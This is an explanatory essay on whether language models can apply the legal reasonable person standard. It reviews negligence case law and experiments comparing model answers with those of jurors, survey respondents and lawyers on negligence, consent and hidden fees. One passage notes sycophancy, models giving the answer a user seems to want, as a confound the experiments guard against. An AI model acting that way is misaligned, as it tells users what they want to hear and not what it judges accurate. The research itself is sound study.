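# Whether language models can apply the reasonable person standard

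## What the reasonable person standard asks, and what counts as matching human judgment

The reasonable person standard is a legal test that compares what someone did or understood with what a reasonable person would have done or understood in the same circumstances. Courts apply it to accidents, contracts, police stops, advertisements and much else. Since 2024, researchers have put questions of this kind to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the answers with those of survey respondents, jurors and judges. Whether the models match human judgment depends on whose judgment they are compared with, and in what respect.

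How long may a shop leave spilled milk on its floor before it has to pay for a customer's fall? The California Supreme Court faced a version of this question in *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001). Richard Ortega slipped on a puddle of milk beside the refrigerator in a Kmart store and tore ligaments in his knee. Nobody could show how long the milk had been there. A former store manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes, but admitted that the puddle might have been two hours old. The jury awarded Ortega $47,200, and the court let the verdict stand.

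Ortega's claim was for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, which makes a person liable for the harm it causes. A shop owes its customers reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety, and that care includes inspecting the floor at reasonable intervals. The court declined to say how long an interval is reasonable, leaving that as a question of fact for the jury in each case. It repeated an earlier court's remark that a grocer must keep a closer watch than shopkeepers whose goods are less likely to end up on the floor. One earlier California jury had found against a shop over a 20-minute gap in inspections while a clerk took a coffee break. The Fresno County Superior Court (2025) still quoted *Ortega* for the proposition that there is no exact time limit.

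A legislature could end the uncertainty by ordering shops to inspect every aisle every 20 minutes. That would be a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, whereas reasonable care is a standard, which leaves the answer to judgment in the case. Similarly, a lease that promises 24 hours' notice before the landlord enters sets a rule, while one that promises reasonable notice sets a standard. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, use the grocery spill to draw the same contrast, and they point out that one can approach the question by finding out how long stores usually take to clean up or by asking how long they should take.

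California jurors get very little guidance on what counts as reasonable care. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), the model instruction that judges read to them, defines negligence as doing what a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or failing to do what such a person would do. Jurors must then decide how that person would have acted. The notes to the instruction quote the state's supreme court as saying that the standard stays constant while the amount of care it demands varies with the risk. This matters for any test of a language model, because a model that gave the same number of minutes for a supermarket at noon and a bookshop at closing time would be treating the standard as a fixed rule.

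### The hayrick and the barge

Lawyers usually trace the standard to an English case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). The defendant had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to the plaintiff's cottages. Badly stacked hay can heat up and ignite by itself, and people warned him repeatedly over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when he was advised to take the haystack down, he said "he would chance it." He made a chimney through the hay, but it caught fire and the cottages burned down.

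The trial judge told the jury that the defendant had to show the caution of a prudent man. The defendant's lawyers sought a new trial, arguing that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he was not to blame for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal refused. He said that under their test liability would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual," and he held to the caution that "a man of ordinary prudence would observe." The test is therefore external. The jury compares the defendant with a person of ordinary prudence, and his sincere belief that the hay was safe does not excuse him.

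The judges did not think the standard was new. Tindal pointed to older cases on borrowed goods, in which courts had always used the care of a prudent man as the standard. Simon Stern, in an abstract titled *Whence Cometh the Legal Notion of "The Reasonable Person"?* (2015), finds a similar figure in *R. v. Jones*, a 1703 fraud case that used the "person of an ordinary capacity" to distinguish a civil wrong from a crime.

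In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand tried to say what the prudent person weighs. His court, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had to decide who should pay for a sunken barge. The barge had broken loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had been gone for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, known as the Hand formula, the owner is liable if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability times the loss, or B < PL.

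Some invented figures show how this works for the milk. Suppose an extra round of inspections would cost the shop $20 a day, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a customer having a fall that the extra round would have prevented. If the loss is $47,200, the sum Ortega won, PL is $47.20. That is more than the $20 burden, so a shop that skips the round is negligent. In a quieter shop, where the chance is only 1 in 5,000, PL is $9.44 and skipping the round is not negligent.

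Hand put no numbers into the formula, and he introduced it with a "possibly." He used it mainly to explain why there could be no general rule about absent bargees. The danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded, but it must be weighed against the bargee's freedom, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison." He left open whether local custom should decide if a bargee may go ashore at night. The basic instruction given to California jurors does not include the formula. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), which covers unsafe property, comes closer by listing factors that jurors may consider, including the location of the property and the likelihood that someone would come onto it as the plaintiff did. How much weight ordinary people give to cost and probability without a formula is an empirical question, and some of the experiments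 with language models depend on the answer.

### Words, and three views of the reasonable person

The law asks a similar question when it looks for the ordinary meaning of a statute or contract, which is what its words would mean to ordinary speakers of the language. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, cites Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1899 asked what the words would mean in the mouth of a normal speaker of English, and Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that the most useful method might be to poll 100 such speakers. Arbel's opening example involves both ordinary meaning and the reasonable person standard. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a man claimed a fighter jet that a television commercial had shown among the prizes for collecting Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim because she thought no reasonable person would have taken the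 commercial for an offer. She took no poll, and Arbel doubts that a judge alone in her chambers can know what the teenagers the commercial addressed would have thought.

Whether a poll would have settled the matter depends on how one defines the reasonable person. On the descriptive view, the reasonable person reflects how people actually behave and think, so good data on both come close to answering the question. On the normative view, the reasonable person is an ideal of how people ought to behave. Hand took this view in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where he wrote that some precautions are so imperative that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. Others combine the two views; the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, for example, calls reasonableness partly statistical and partly prescriptive. Most people who hold the normative view still accept lay judgment, the judgment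 of people without legal training, as relevant evidence. Whether the reasonable person is simply an average remains disputed.

### Who decides, and three human baselines

In an American negligence trial, the judge states the standard and the jury applies it. If the judge thinks reasonable minds could not differ about the result, the judge decides alone, as Wood did. Some cases never have a jury. In *Carroll Towing*, a trial judge found the facts and three appeal judges decided liability. Over time, a court decision or a statute can also settle what care a recurring situation requires, and the standard then becomes something like a rule on that point.

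So "human judgment" could mean the judgment of at least three groups, survey respondents, jurors or judges, and each gives researchers a different human baseline, the answers they compare with a model's. Survey respondents are the easiest to recruit in large numbers. They read a short invented case, called a vignette, or just a one-line question, and answer within seconds; the 500 people whom Patel and colleagues recruited took less than seven minutes on average to answer 25 questions and fill in a form about themselves. Unlike survey respondents, jurors hear witnesses, argue with each other and swear to follow the judge's instructions. But a real jury returns one verdict on one set of facts, so researchers who want many verdicts on the same facts have to stage mock trials. Judges have legal training and give written reasons, but a language model may already have been trained on their published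 opinions.

A model's answers could match one group's judgments but not another's, because the groups disagree with each other. If its answer to a contract question matches that of 500 consumers, that is weak evidence of how a court would rule. If its answer matches a published ruling, the model may be predicting judges well, or it may be reproducing a ruling from its training data.

### How a model comes to give an answer

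Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model processes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. That text includes judicial opinions, law review articles, and everyday talk in which people blame and excuse one another. In the second, people compare or rate answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Arbel argues that both stages give models a "majoritarian bent," a pull toward common opinions, which he considers an advantage for simulating a reasonable person and a danger for minority views.

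When a model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one more or less at random. The same prompt can therefore yield an answer of 10 minutes one time and 15 the next. Researchers make use of this variation by sampling, which means asking the same question many times. Patel and colleagues asked each of 26 models every question 20 times. Sessions run through a programming interface can start with no memory of earlier ones, so one session's answer cannot influence another's. Arbel therefore treats each session as a separate experimental subject and randomly assigns it one version of a story. However, 20 answers from one model all come from the same set of learned numbers, so their variation is not the same as disagreement among 20 people with different lives.

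To reflect some of that difference, researchers use persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a described person. One of Arbel's prompts describes Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democratic. The persona is also meant to move the model away from its usual voice of a well-informed assistant. It is less certain whether it brings the model closer to real people of that description. Arbel cites work suggesting that many such demographic matches result from the prompt's wording and disappear once researchers vet the prompts carefully.

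### What "tracking" can mean

Researchers who report that models track human judgment may mean different things. Suppose people rate, on a ten-point scale, the negligence of a shop that inspected its aisles once an hour. Half read that nearby shops do the same, and half read that nearby shops inspect every 15 minutes. If the average rating is 4 in the first group and 6 in the second, while a model's averages are 5 and 9, the model's ratings change in the same direction as people's but by twice as much.

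Arbel calls a model aligned if it passes the test of direction. He does not compare raw scores because a model's 6 out of 10 may not mean what a person's does, and he reports that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. A model whose scores moved up or down at random would pass half the time, so the evidence has to come from repeated success with different facts. For many legal purposes the size of the change also matters, because liability has a threshold, and a model that gives one fact too much weight can push a case across it.

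A model's answers can have the same median as people's but vary less. Suppose five people say a shop may leave a spill for 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60 minutes, and a model asked five times says 10 each time. Both medians are 10, but the median distance from 10 is 5 minutes for the people and zero for the model. Comparing only the medians would miss this homogeneity in the model's answers. Patel and colleagues therefore test spread separately, and use other tests for the overall shape of the answers and for whether the model's tend to be higher or lower than people's. To test whether they tend to be higher or lower, they estimate the chance that a randomly drawn model answer exceeds a randomly drawn human one, counting ties as half. In the example, the model's 10 exceeds one of the five human answers and ties with two, which gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, slightly below the 0.5 that would indicate no tendency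 either way. Because this test compares answers to a single question, it cannot show whether the model's answers would shift as people's do if a fact changed.

How much people disagree also matters legally, because it bears on who should decide a case. A case goes to a jury when reasonable minds might differ. Someone who consulted only the model in the example would conclude that nobody disputes the 10 minutes.

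A result should also hold when the question is reworded. "How long may a shop leave a spill?" and "How soon must a shop clean up a spill?" should get the same number. If a model answers 20 minutes to one and 5 to the other, it shows prompt sensitivity, meaning that its answer changes when only the wording does. Its agreement with people on one wording may then be luck. People react to wording too, so a fair test gives both versions to people and to the model.

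### Predicting people and applying the law

None of these measures shows that an answer is legally right. Patel and colleagues say they compare distributions of answers rather than legal correctness, because their questions have no single correct number. A model can predict what people would say without applying the standard correctly. If Hand was right that a whole trade can be careless, a model that accurately reports what the trade considers normal will sometimes excuse negligence. A model can also state the Hand formula correctly but fail to predict how jurors would react to a shop with milk on its floor. Arbel tests models on changed facts in unfamiliar stories because a question about a famous case or a textbook definition mostly tests memory.

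Which of the two abilities matters depends on how the model is used. Arbel cites an estimate that each survey the US government runs costs $65,000, and industry figures of up to $60,000 for a mock trial. A model that predicted respondents' answers well would be a cheap substitute. A judge could also use it to check an intuition about ordinary people before ruling, and some judges have already asked chatbots questions about meaning. These uses require only prediction, because a person still decides what to make of the answer.

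AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer for someone, are a harder case. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions in high-stakes settings such as government. Much of the law that an agent would have to follow speaks of reasonable care, and the agent would have to apply that standard before acting, without a jury. The paper leaves open whether the agent should rely on its own reading of the law, which might be wildly unorthodox, or on a prediction of how a court would rule. That prediction must not assume that the agent could bribe the judge or hide the evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect that in some settings it may be harder to establish that an agent was negligent than that it had a certain intent. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) raises a more basic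 difficulty, which is that the law now imposes its duties on persons, so it is unclear how an agent could break it.

It is also unsettled whether an agent should be only as careful as people are. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, would consider it significant progress if agents behaved reasonably in the legal sense, and they regard comparisons with human judgment as already informative. But they report the objection that a human baseline is too low for machines that can outperform people at many tasks. One proposal they describe would treat an AI system's conduct as unreasonable if the system causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same activity. A court that adopted this test would compare injury rates and would not need to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

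## Randomized vignette experiments repeated on models: negligence, consent and hidden fees

Researchers can test a model against lay judgment by repeating an experiment already run on people, using the people's answers as the human baseline. Arbel did this with three published American studies. One asked when people call a defendant negligent, one whether a person who was lied to has consented, and one what people make of a fee hidden in the fine print of a contract. As Arbel reads the studies, lay respondents in all three departed from what legal textbooks teach, so a model that only repeated the textbooks should fail to match them.

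### Sessions as experimental subjects

Arbel calls his method a silicon randomized controlled trial. In an ordinary randomized trial, each person reads a randomly chosen version of a story, so the researcher can attribute a reliable difference between the groups' answers to the difference between the versions. Arbel replaces the people with model sessions. He tested eight models current in 2025: GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4-Fast, Mistral Medium, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max. He used all eight in the experiments on consent and the hidden fee, and seven in the one on negligence. He ran each experiment once with persona prompts and once without.

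Arbel guards against recall by using unfamiliar stories and, in the first two experiments, by scoring how the average rating changes when one fact changes, rather than the rating itself. A model may have learned from case law that reasonable care requires salting an icy sidewalk, but it could not work out from that alone how far to change its rating when 90% of owners in the story salt theirs instead of 10%.

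The method also has to account for sycophancy, the tendency of models to give the answer that the user seems to want. A model that reads two versions of a story side by side can infer from the difference which fact the experimenter cares about. Showing only one version per session removes that cue.

These safeguards are weaker if a model was trained on the original study. All three studies came out in 2020 or 2021, years before the models did, and *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger 2021), the source of the negligence experiment, prints the full stories in an appendix. A model that had learned from that article that people blame a defendant who departs from common practice could raise its rating on reading "90%" without seeing the 10% version. Random assignment would not prevent this, and it does not stop a model from guessing what a short story that ends on a percentage is testing.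 Arbel accepts that he cannot rule out leakage from training data.

The results give some evidence against simple copying. A model that reproduced Jaeger's findings would have ignored the cost of a precaution, and the models did not. A better test would be to write new stories, collect people's answers to them after the models' training had ended, and compare those with the models' answers.

The negligence experiment produced more than 5,500 answers, but they came from seven models and four stories. More sessions make the average for those models and stories more precise, but they don't show what would happen with a fifth story.

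### Negligence: common practice and cost

Jaeger recruited 99 US residents through an online platform to act as jurors. They read a standard jury instruction on negligence, which stayed on the screen throughout, and had to answer a question about it correctly before going on. Each then decided four cases in which a company had declined to take a precaution that would have prevented an injury. In one, a man was burned in a road accident, and the defendant could have prevented the burns by buying chemical trucks with reinforced sides.

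Two facts varied from case to case: whether 10% or 90% of those in the company's position would have bought the reinforced trucks, and whether those trucks would cost $25,000 or $75,000 more than ordinary ones. In every case, the reinforced trucks would save society an expected $50,000. The Hand formula treats a company as negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, so the company is negligent at $25,000 but not at $75,000.

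Jaeger asked each juror for a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and combined the two into what he calls a 21-point scale. A verdict of "not negligent" scores 10 minus the rating, and "negligent" scores 11 plus the rating, so scores run from 0 (fully confident that the company was not negligent) to 21 (fully confident that it was).

The average was 15.25 when 90% would have taken the precaution and 10.27 when 10% would have, a shift of 4.98 points. Whether the precaution was worth its cost moved the average by only 1.11 points, from 12.20 to 13.31. That difference was not statistically significant (p = .134, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time if cost had no effect). The verdicts followed the same pattern, with people finding the company negligent in 77% of the 90% cases and 49% of the 10% cases. Something besides these two facts also influenced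 the verdicts, because 42% of the jurors held the company negligent even when it had followed common practice and the precaution cost more than it was worth.

Arbel followed this design with 99 personas for each model. Every persona judged all four combinations of facts, each in a new session. The table compares the models' average shifts with people's, in points on Jaeger's scale.

| | Precaution common rather than rare | Precaution worth its cost rather than not | Ratio |
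|---|---|---|---|
| People (Jaeger) | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Models with personas (Arbel) | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Models without personas (Arbel) | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 to 1 |

Both facts shifted the models' ratings in the same direction as people's, but much further. Common practice affected the models' ratings more than cost did. With personas, common practice shifted their ratings about twice as far as people's, and cost shifted them about four times as far.

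Part of the excess may come from the way the score combines verdict and confidence. If a change in common practice flips the verdict of a juror whose confidence is 3, the score goes from 7 to 14. If the juror's confidence is 9, it goes from 1 to 20. A model that changed its verdict as often as people do, but with more confidence, would therefore show a larger effect, so a larger effect doesn't establish that the model changed its verdict more often.

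Memory accounts for another part of the difference between the models and people. Jaeger's participants judged four cases in a row and could compare them, whereas each model session contained only one. In the first case each person judged, which is a closer comparison, common practice raised the average by 6.0 points, from 9.21 to 15.21. The models' shift of 9.71 points is still 1.6 times as large.

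### What the shared ranking is worth

Arbel's main claim about negligence is that models rank common practice above cost, as people do. In his main analysis, six of the seven models did so, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model ranked the two factors at random, six or more would match the human ranking about 6% of the time. That figure assumes the models are independent, but their developers train them on much of the same text.

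The ranking is least informative when the two facts point in opposite directions. For example, a company may skip a cheap, worthwhile precaution that almost nobody in its trade takes, an omission Hand thought inexcusable however widespread. Common practice counts in the company's favor, and the precaution's low cost counts against it. If the two effects simply add up, cost cancels about 22% of the effect of common practice in people's ratings, about 45% in the ratings of models with personas, and about 79% in those of models without. All three groups rank the facts in the same order, but the two effects come close to offsetting each other only in the models without personas.

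A model can therefore pass Arbel's test while disagreeing with people about who should win such a case. Mistral Medium came closest to avoiding this disagreement. Its shifts of 7.42 points for common practice and 1.69 for cost give a ratio of 4.4 to 1, almost the same as people's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's shift for common practice, 6.23 points, was even closer to people's, but its shift for cost was among the largest. GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek R1 exceeded people's shift for common practice by the most. An average over seven models hides these differences, and someone who consulted only one model would get that model's ratio.

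The persona prompts reduced the models' average error on cost from 5.64 points to 3.30 but raised their average error on common practice from 3.52 to 4.72. Arbel reports an overall improvement of 0.77 points, weighting the models and the two facts equally. He cannot rule out that personas merely add random noise, but noise alone is an unlikely explanation because it would not raise the average effect of one fact while lowering that of the other. The pattern fits better with the default assistant relying on textbook reasoning about costs, as a law student might, and doing so less when told to answer as Mary Alvarez. Its answers would still be less moderate than a survey respondent's.

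Arbel concludes that the models must have learned to rank custom first from the way ordinary people talk about carelessness, because legal treatises put costs and benefits first and treat custom as mere evidence. But the contrast between legal and lay language is less sharp than this argument requires. Scholars whom Jaeger cites point out that no American state defines negligence by the Hand formula and that jury instructions almost never mention it. Courts have also long considered evidence of custom. Justice Holmes wrote in 1903 that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," and even judges who say that custom is not conclusive still discuss it. A model trained mainly on judicial opinions might therefore also rank custom above costs and benefits.

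### Whether people really ignore cost

The models' sensitivity to cost is an error only if people are insensitive to it. Arbel suggests that people may care somewhat about cost and that Jaeger's experiment was too small to detect it. He proposes repeating the human study with more statistical power to see whether the measured effect of cost rises closer to the effect found in the models.

Jaeger had already done something close to this in the second experiment of the same article. He was concerned that he had varied cost less than custom, since 90% is nine times 10% while $75,000 is only three times $25,000, so he widened the gap in cost and recruited 111 new participants. A precaution that cost $100,000 now prevented an expected loss of either $900,000 or $11,111. Custom again mattered, by 3.02 points, but cost did not. The average was 13.53 when the precaution was worth its cost and 13.70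 when it was not, a difference in the wrong direction. Jaeger's statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to 1.1 points for the effect of cost. The models' effect of 4.41 points is far outside that interval, so a shortage of participants is a poor explanation for the gap between people and models in this design.

*The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, a 2025 article by Jaeger in the *Yale Law Journal*, reported five experiments with 1,046 participants that used a different design and got a different result. The stories gave full information about burden, probability and loss but none about what other people do. In the first experiment, a farmer chooses between a safe farming method and a cheaper one that may cause a landslide. The landslide happens and destroys his neighbor's barn. The safe method costs either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide with the cheaper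 one is either 0.2% or 20%, and the barn is worth either $4,000 or $400,000. Jaeger chose the numbers so that the $6 burden was always less than the expected loss and the $100,000 burden was always more.

Participants rated Dylan's negligence from 1 to 8. Ratings averaged 5.95 when the safe method was worth its cost and 4.35 when it was not. The probability of a landslide also affected the ratings, whether or not the safe method was worth its cost. They averaged 5.63 at the higher probability and 4.67 at the lower one. The value of the barn made no difference. The formula does not require spending $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of losing $4,000, an expected loss of $800, yet 44% of the participants who read that version held Dylan negligent.

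Cost justification influenced the ratings in four of the five experiments and probability in all five, while the size of the loss had a separate effect in only one. Probability still mattered in the last experiment, even though the vignette included the cost-benefit calculation and stated which method it favored. Jaeger connects this with the Kantian view that it is wrong to impose a significant risk on others without their consent, even if avoiding the risk would be expensive. He also notes that a general human tendency to fear a likely small loss more than an unlikely large one would produce the same pattern.

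So people do respond to cost, at least when nobody has told them what is customary. Jaeger thinks the information about custom may have outweighed cost in 2021. His later results suggest that people may instead be less willing to excuse a business because safety was expensive. Of the five later experiments, the only one in which cost had no significant effect was also the only one with a company as defendant, and every defendant in the two 2021 experiments on cost was a company. The 2025 figures may also overstate the role of cost, because omitting a $4 or $6 precaution looks inexcusable even to someone who hasn't weighed its price against the risk.

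The finding that people rank custom above cost therefore describes their answers to one kind of story, which reports custom as a percentage and has a corporate defendant. In that kind of story, Arbel's models matched the ranking but responded to cost about as strongly as people do in another kind. Cost moved people by 1.6 points in the farm case, or 23% of the scale's range, and it moved the models by 4.41 points, or 21% of theirs. The stories and the cost gaps differ too much for that similarity to prove anything, but a model that gave cost the same weight in both kinds of story would fail to reproduce a difference in how people judge them.

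The 2025 experiments would make a harder test than the one Arbel ran. In the Hand formula, probability and loss matter equally because only their product counts. Given the numbers Jaeger chose, a model that applied the formula to Dylan's case would respond only to the burden. A model that tracked lay judgment would also respond to probability, mostly disregard the size of the loss, and accept expense as an excuse more readily from an individual than from a company. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, would be a useful model to test because its training ended before the article appeared.

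Such a test should rely on models' ratings rather than the reasons they give. Jaeger asked his participants how much each piece of information had influenced them, and their reports were unreliable. In the first experiment they rated burden, probability and loss about equally influential, although the loss had made no difference to their ratings of Dylan. A model whose explanations resembled theirs would be matching an inaccurate account of how people judged.

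The third experiment in the 2021 article suggests another improvement, which is to test more percentages. Sixty people judged cases in which 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 90% of others would have taken the precaution. Their average rating rose from 10.85 at 0% to 15.77 at 90%, with no visible jump at 50%, so people seemed to treat the percentage as a matter of degree. A model could instead apply a cutoff, calling the defendant careless as soon as most others would have taken the precaution. Arbel's experiment used only 10% and 90%, so it cannot distinguish these two patterns, and the difference bears directly on whether a model has turned a standard into a rule.

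### Consent obtained by a lie

The second study that Arbel repeated comes from Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020). A customer buys something in a shop mainly to earn reward points for a trip. He cares little what the item is because he plans to give it to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what he is buying, saying it is a bicycle when it is a camera. Sommers calls this an essential lie. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but falsely says the purchase will earn points. This is a material lie, one about a term that matters to the customer. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered to him.

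They thought the lie about the points mattered more than the lie about the item (an average of 6.31 against 5.46). Yet they also thought the customer had consented more when the clerk lied about the points (4.72 against 3.68). People seem to reason that someone who knows what he is buying has agreed to buy it, even if he was cheated about the terms.

Arbel assigned each of 202 personas to one of the two lies and ran every persona on all eight models. With personas, the models rated the lie about the points as mattering more (6.41 against 5.00) but also as leaving more consent (2.42 against 2.08). On each rating, seven of the eight models moved in the human direction. If direction were random, at least seven would do so about 3.5% of the time. This tests direction better than the negligence experiment because a model has to match two shifts that seem to conflict. A model that reasoned only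 from harm to the victim would get the shift in consent wrong.

The effect sizes match less well between people and models. The lie about the points raised consent ratings by 1.04 among people and by 0.35 among the models. Its effect on importance ratings was larger among the models (1.40) than among people (0.85). Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no reliable shift in consent ratings (−0.10).

The models' low ratings are a larger problem than their small shift. On average, Sommers's respondents rated the customer who was lied to about his points above the scale's midpoint of 4, leaning toward the view that he had consented, and the customer who was lied to about the item slightly below it. The models rated both far below the midpoint. A judge relying on them would wrongly conclude that ordinary people firmly deny that the first customer consented. Arbel's test of direction does not detect this error.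 The low ratings may also explain the small shift, because an average of 2.08 on a scale that starts at 1 leaves little room for one lie to score below another.

Arbel speculates that the later stage of training may discourage models from saying that a deceived person consented. Personas did not remove the effect, and the consent ratings stayed at the bottom of the scale. But personas apparently led the models to use more of the scale when rating the importance of the lie about the points. The models gave it the maximum rating of 7 in about 73% of answers without personas and about 42% with them.

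The best model also changed from one experiment to the next. Mistral Medium matched people best on negligence, but on consent Grok-4-Fast came closest to people's two shifts when models answered as personas, and GPT-5 Chat came closest when they did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 were furthest off with personas, mainly because they exaggerated how much more the lie about the points mattered. A lawyer therefore could not rely on a model's results on negligence when choosing one for a question about consent.

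Arbel argues, as he does for negligence, that the models cannot have taken the pattern from legal doctrine, because doctrine holds that a material lie undermines consent. Much of contract law does hold this, but the law has also long distinguished lies about the thing itself from lies about the terms. Arbel cites a provision of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, under which consent is ineffective if a misrepresentation concerns the essential character of the conduct. Legal texts that single out essential lies could have nudged the models toward the same ranking as people. The experiment shows that most of the models share the lay pattern, but it doesn't show where they got it.

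### The hidden fee

The third experiment tests whose judgment the models resemble. It uses a story from *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019), a study of contracts whose fine print contradicts what the seller said. A consumer hears from the seller, and reads on a flyer, that there is no fee. He then finds that he is charged $2.99 each time his payment is processed, as the fine print allows. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much he had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it.

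Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that lay respondents are formalists about contracts. They tend to believe that people are bound by what they signed, even if they did not read it and the seller lied about it. Respondents with legal training saw less consent and thought enforcement less likely. The difference has practical effects, because people who think they are bound do not complain. In another of their experiments, fine print made consumers less willing to sue, complain to management or even post a bad review.

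This time Arbel kept the facts of the story the same and compared the models' average ratings directly with those of the two human groups. He reasoned that a regulator who wants to know how the public reads a disclosure needs to know how high the public's ratings are, as well as which way they move when a fact changes.

All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent lower and fairness lowest, as lay respondents did. Three ratings can fall in six orders, so eight matches out of eight are unlikely to be chance. But the lawyers' ratings followed the same order, so the match cannot show that the models think about contracts like laypeople rather than like lawyers.

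Arbel treated each set of three average ratings as a point in space and measured how far each model's point was from the laypeople's and the lawyers'. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the three ratings. Suppose, with invented figures, that laypeople rate consent, fairness and enforcement at 4, 2 and 5, lawyers at 3, 2 and 4, and a model at 3.5, 1.5 and 5. The model is 0.71 from the laypeople and 1.22 from the lawyers. It counts as closer to laypeople only because of its enforcement rating, since it differs from both groups equally on consent and on fairness.

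The models' average ratings were close to laypeople's on enforcement and about midway between laypeople's and lawyers' on consent. On fairness, the models were significantly harsher than laypeople, but this rating does little to distinguish the two groups, since the original study found no significant difference between them on it. Overall, five of the eight models were closer to laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to lawyers. Arbel's introduction describes the models' judgments as closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of elite legal professionals. The five-to-three split does not establish this, since eight coin tosses would give five or more heads 36% of the time.

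Of the 24 model averages (eight models on three questions), 23 fell within one standard deviation of the lay average. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. A standard deviation measures how widely individual people's answers differ, and they differ a good deal about a hidden fee, so a model's average can be far from the lay average and still fall within that range.

Personas brought the models closer to laypeople by about 0.3 points on each rating. The average reduction in distance was barely significant (p = .049), and the number of models that moved closer, six of eight, was not (p = .145). The models' distance from the lawyers did not change significantly. Across the three experiments, personas usually helped a little, but they made the match worse on common practice and did not remove the largest discrepancy on consent.

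It is also unclear who the lawyers were. Arbel writes that they came from Harvard and Yale Law Schools, but describes them in a footnote as 92 clerks working in California courts, alongside 56 lay respondents. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers call them only "legally trained" in the abstract of the version they published in 2020. This matters for the comparison because students or graduates of two elite law schools may judge a $2.99 fee differently from people who work in a state court. The lawyers' answers are also not necessarily correct, since Arbel notes that some courts might not consider the practice deceptive.

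The original article contains experiments that would suit his method better. In one, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers varied whether the seller had lied. When the fine print allowed the fee or other surprise, the lie made little difference to whether laypeople thought the contract would be enforced, or should be. In another, they told some participants about laws against deceptive selling, which weakened the belief that the contract was binding but did not remove it. If a model shared lay formalism, its answers would hardly change with the lie and would change somewhat with the information about the law. Reliance on legal knowledge would instead produce a large change in response to the lie and little change in response to the information. Comparing those shifts would address the question that the distances do not answer.

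### Which uses the results support

Arbel warns that the human studies may contain errors or may not hold for other people and other stories. He also warns that some of the matches may be due to chance because so many models were tested. He proposes that courts that use the models disclose which model and prompt they used.

Arbel's main caution is that models identify what matters better than how much it matters. A regulator could ask a model which of two labels makes a warning more noticeable, but should not expect it to predict that a disclosure will raise average understanding from 3.2 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. In practice, the two questions can be hard to separate. For example, the uses Arbel considers suitable include helping a plaintiff's lawyer decide whether to stress that the defendant departed from industry custom or that the precaution was cheap. Both facts matter, so the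 lawyer needs to know how much each matters relative to the other. In Arbel's negligence experiment, the averages favored stressing custom for six models and cost for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jaeger's later experiments suggest that the better argument may also depend on whether the defendant is a company and whether the jury hears any evidence of custom, neither of which Arbel's experiment varied.

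## Survey comparisons: how much delay, notice or detention is reasonable

Many legal disputes are about an amount, such as how many hours of notice a landlord must give before entering or how many weeks a criminal defendant can wait for trial. In these disputes, researchers can ask both people and models for a number, instead of comparing their ratings of stories as Arbel did.

### Between the average and the ideal

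The main comparison of this kind takes half its questions from Tobia's *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018). Tobia wanted to know whether ordinary people treat the reasonable amount as the common amount or the right amount. He suspected that they place it between the two.

Tobia recruited 217 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them about 13 quantities that matter in law. One group estimated the average amount, another the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group estimated the reasonable amount after reading how jurors compare what someone did with what would have been reasonable. He calls this group's answers the legally reasonable amounts.

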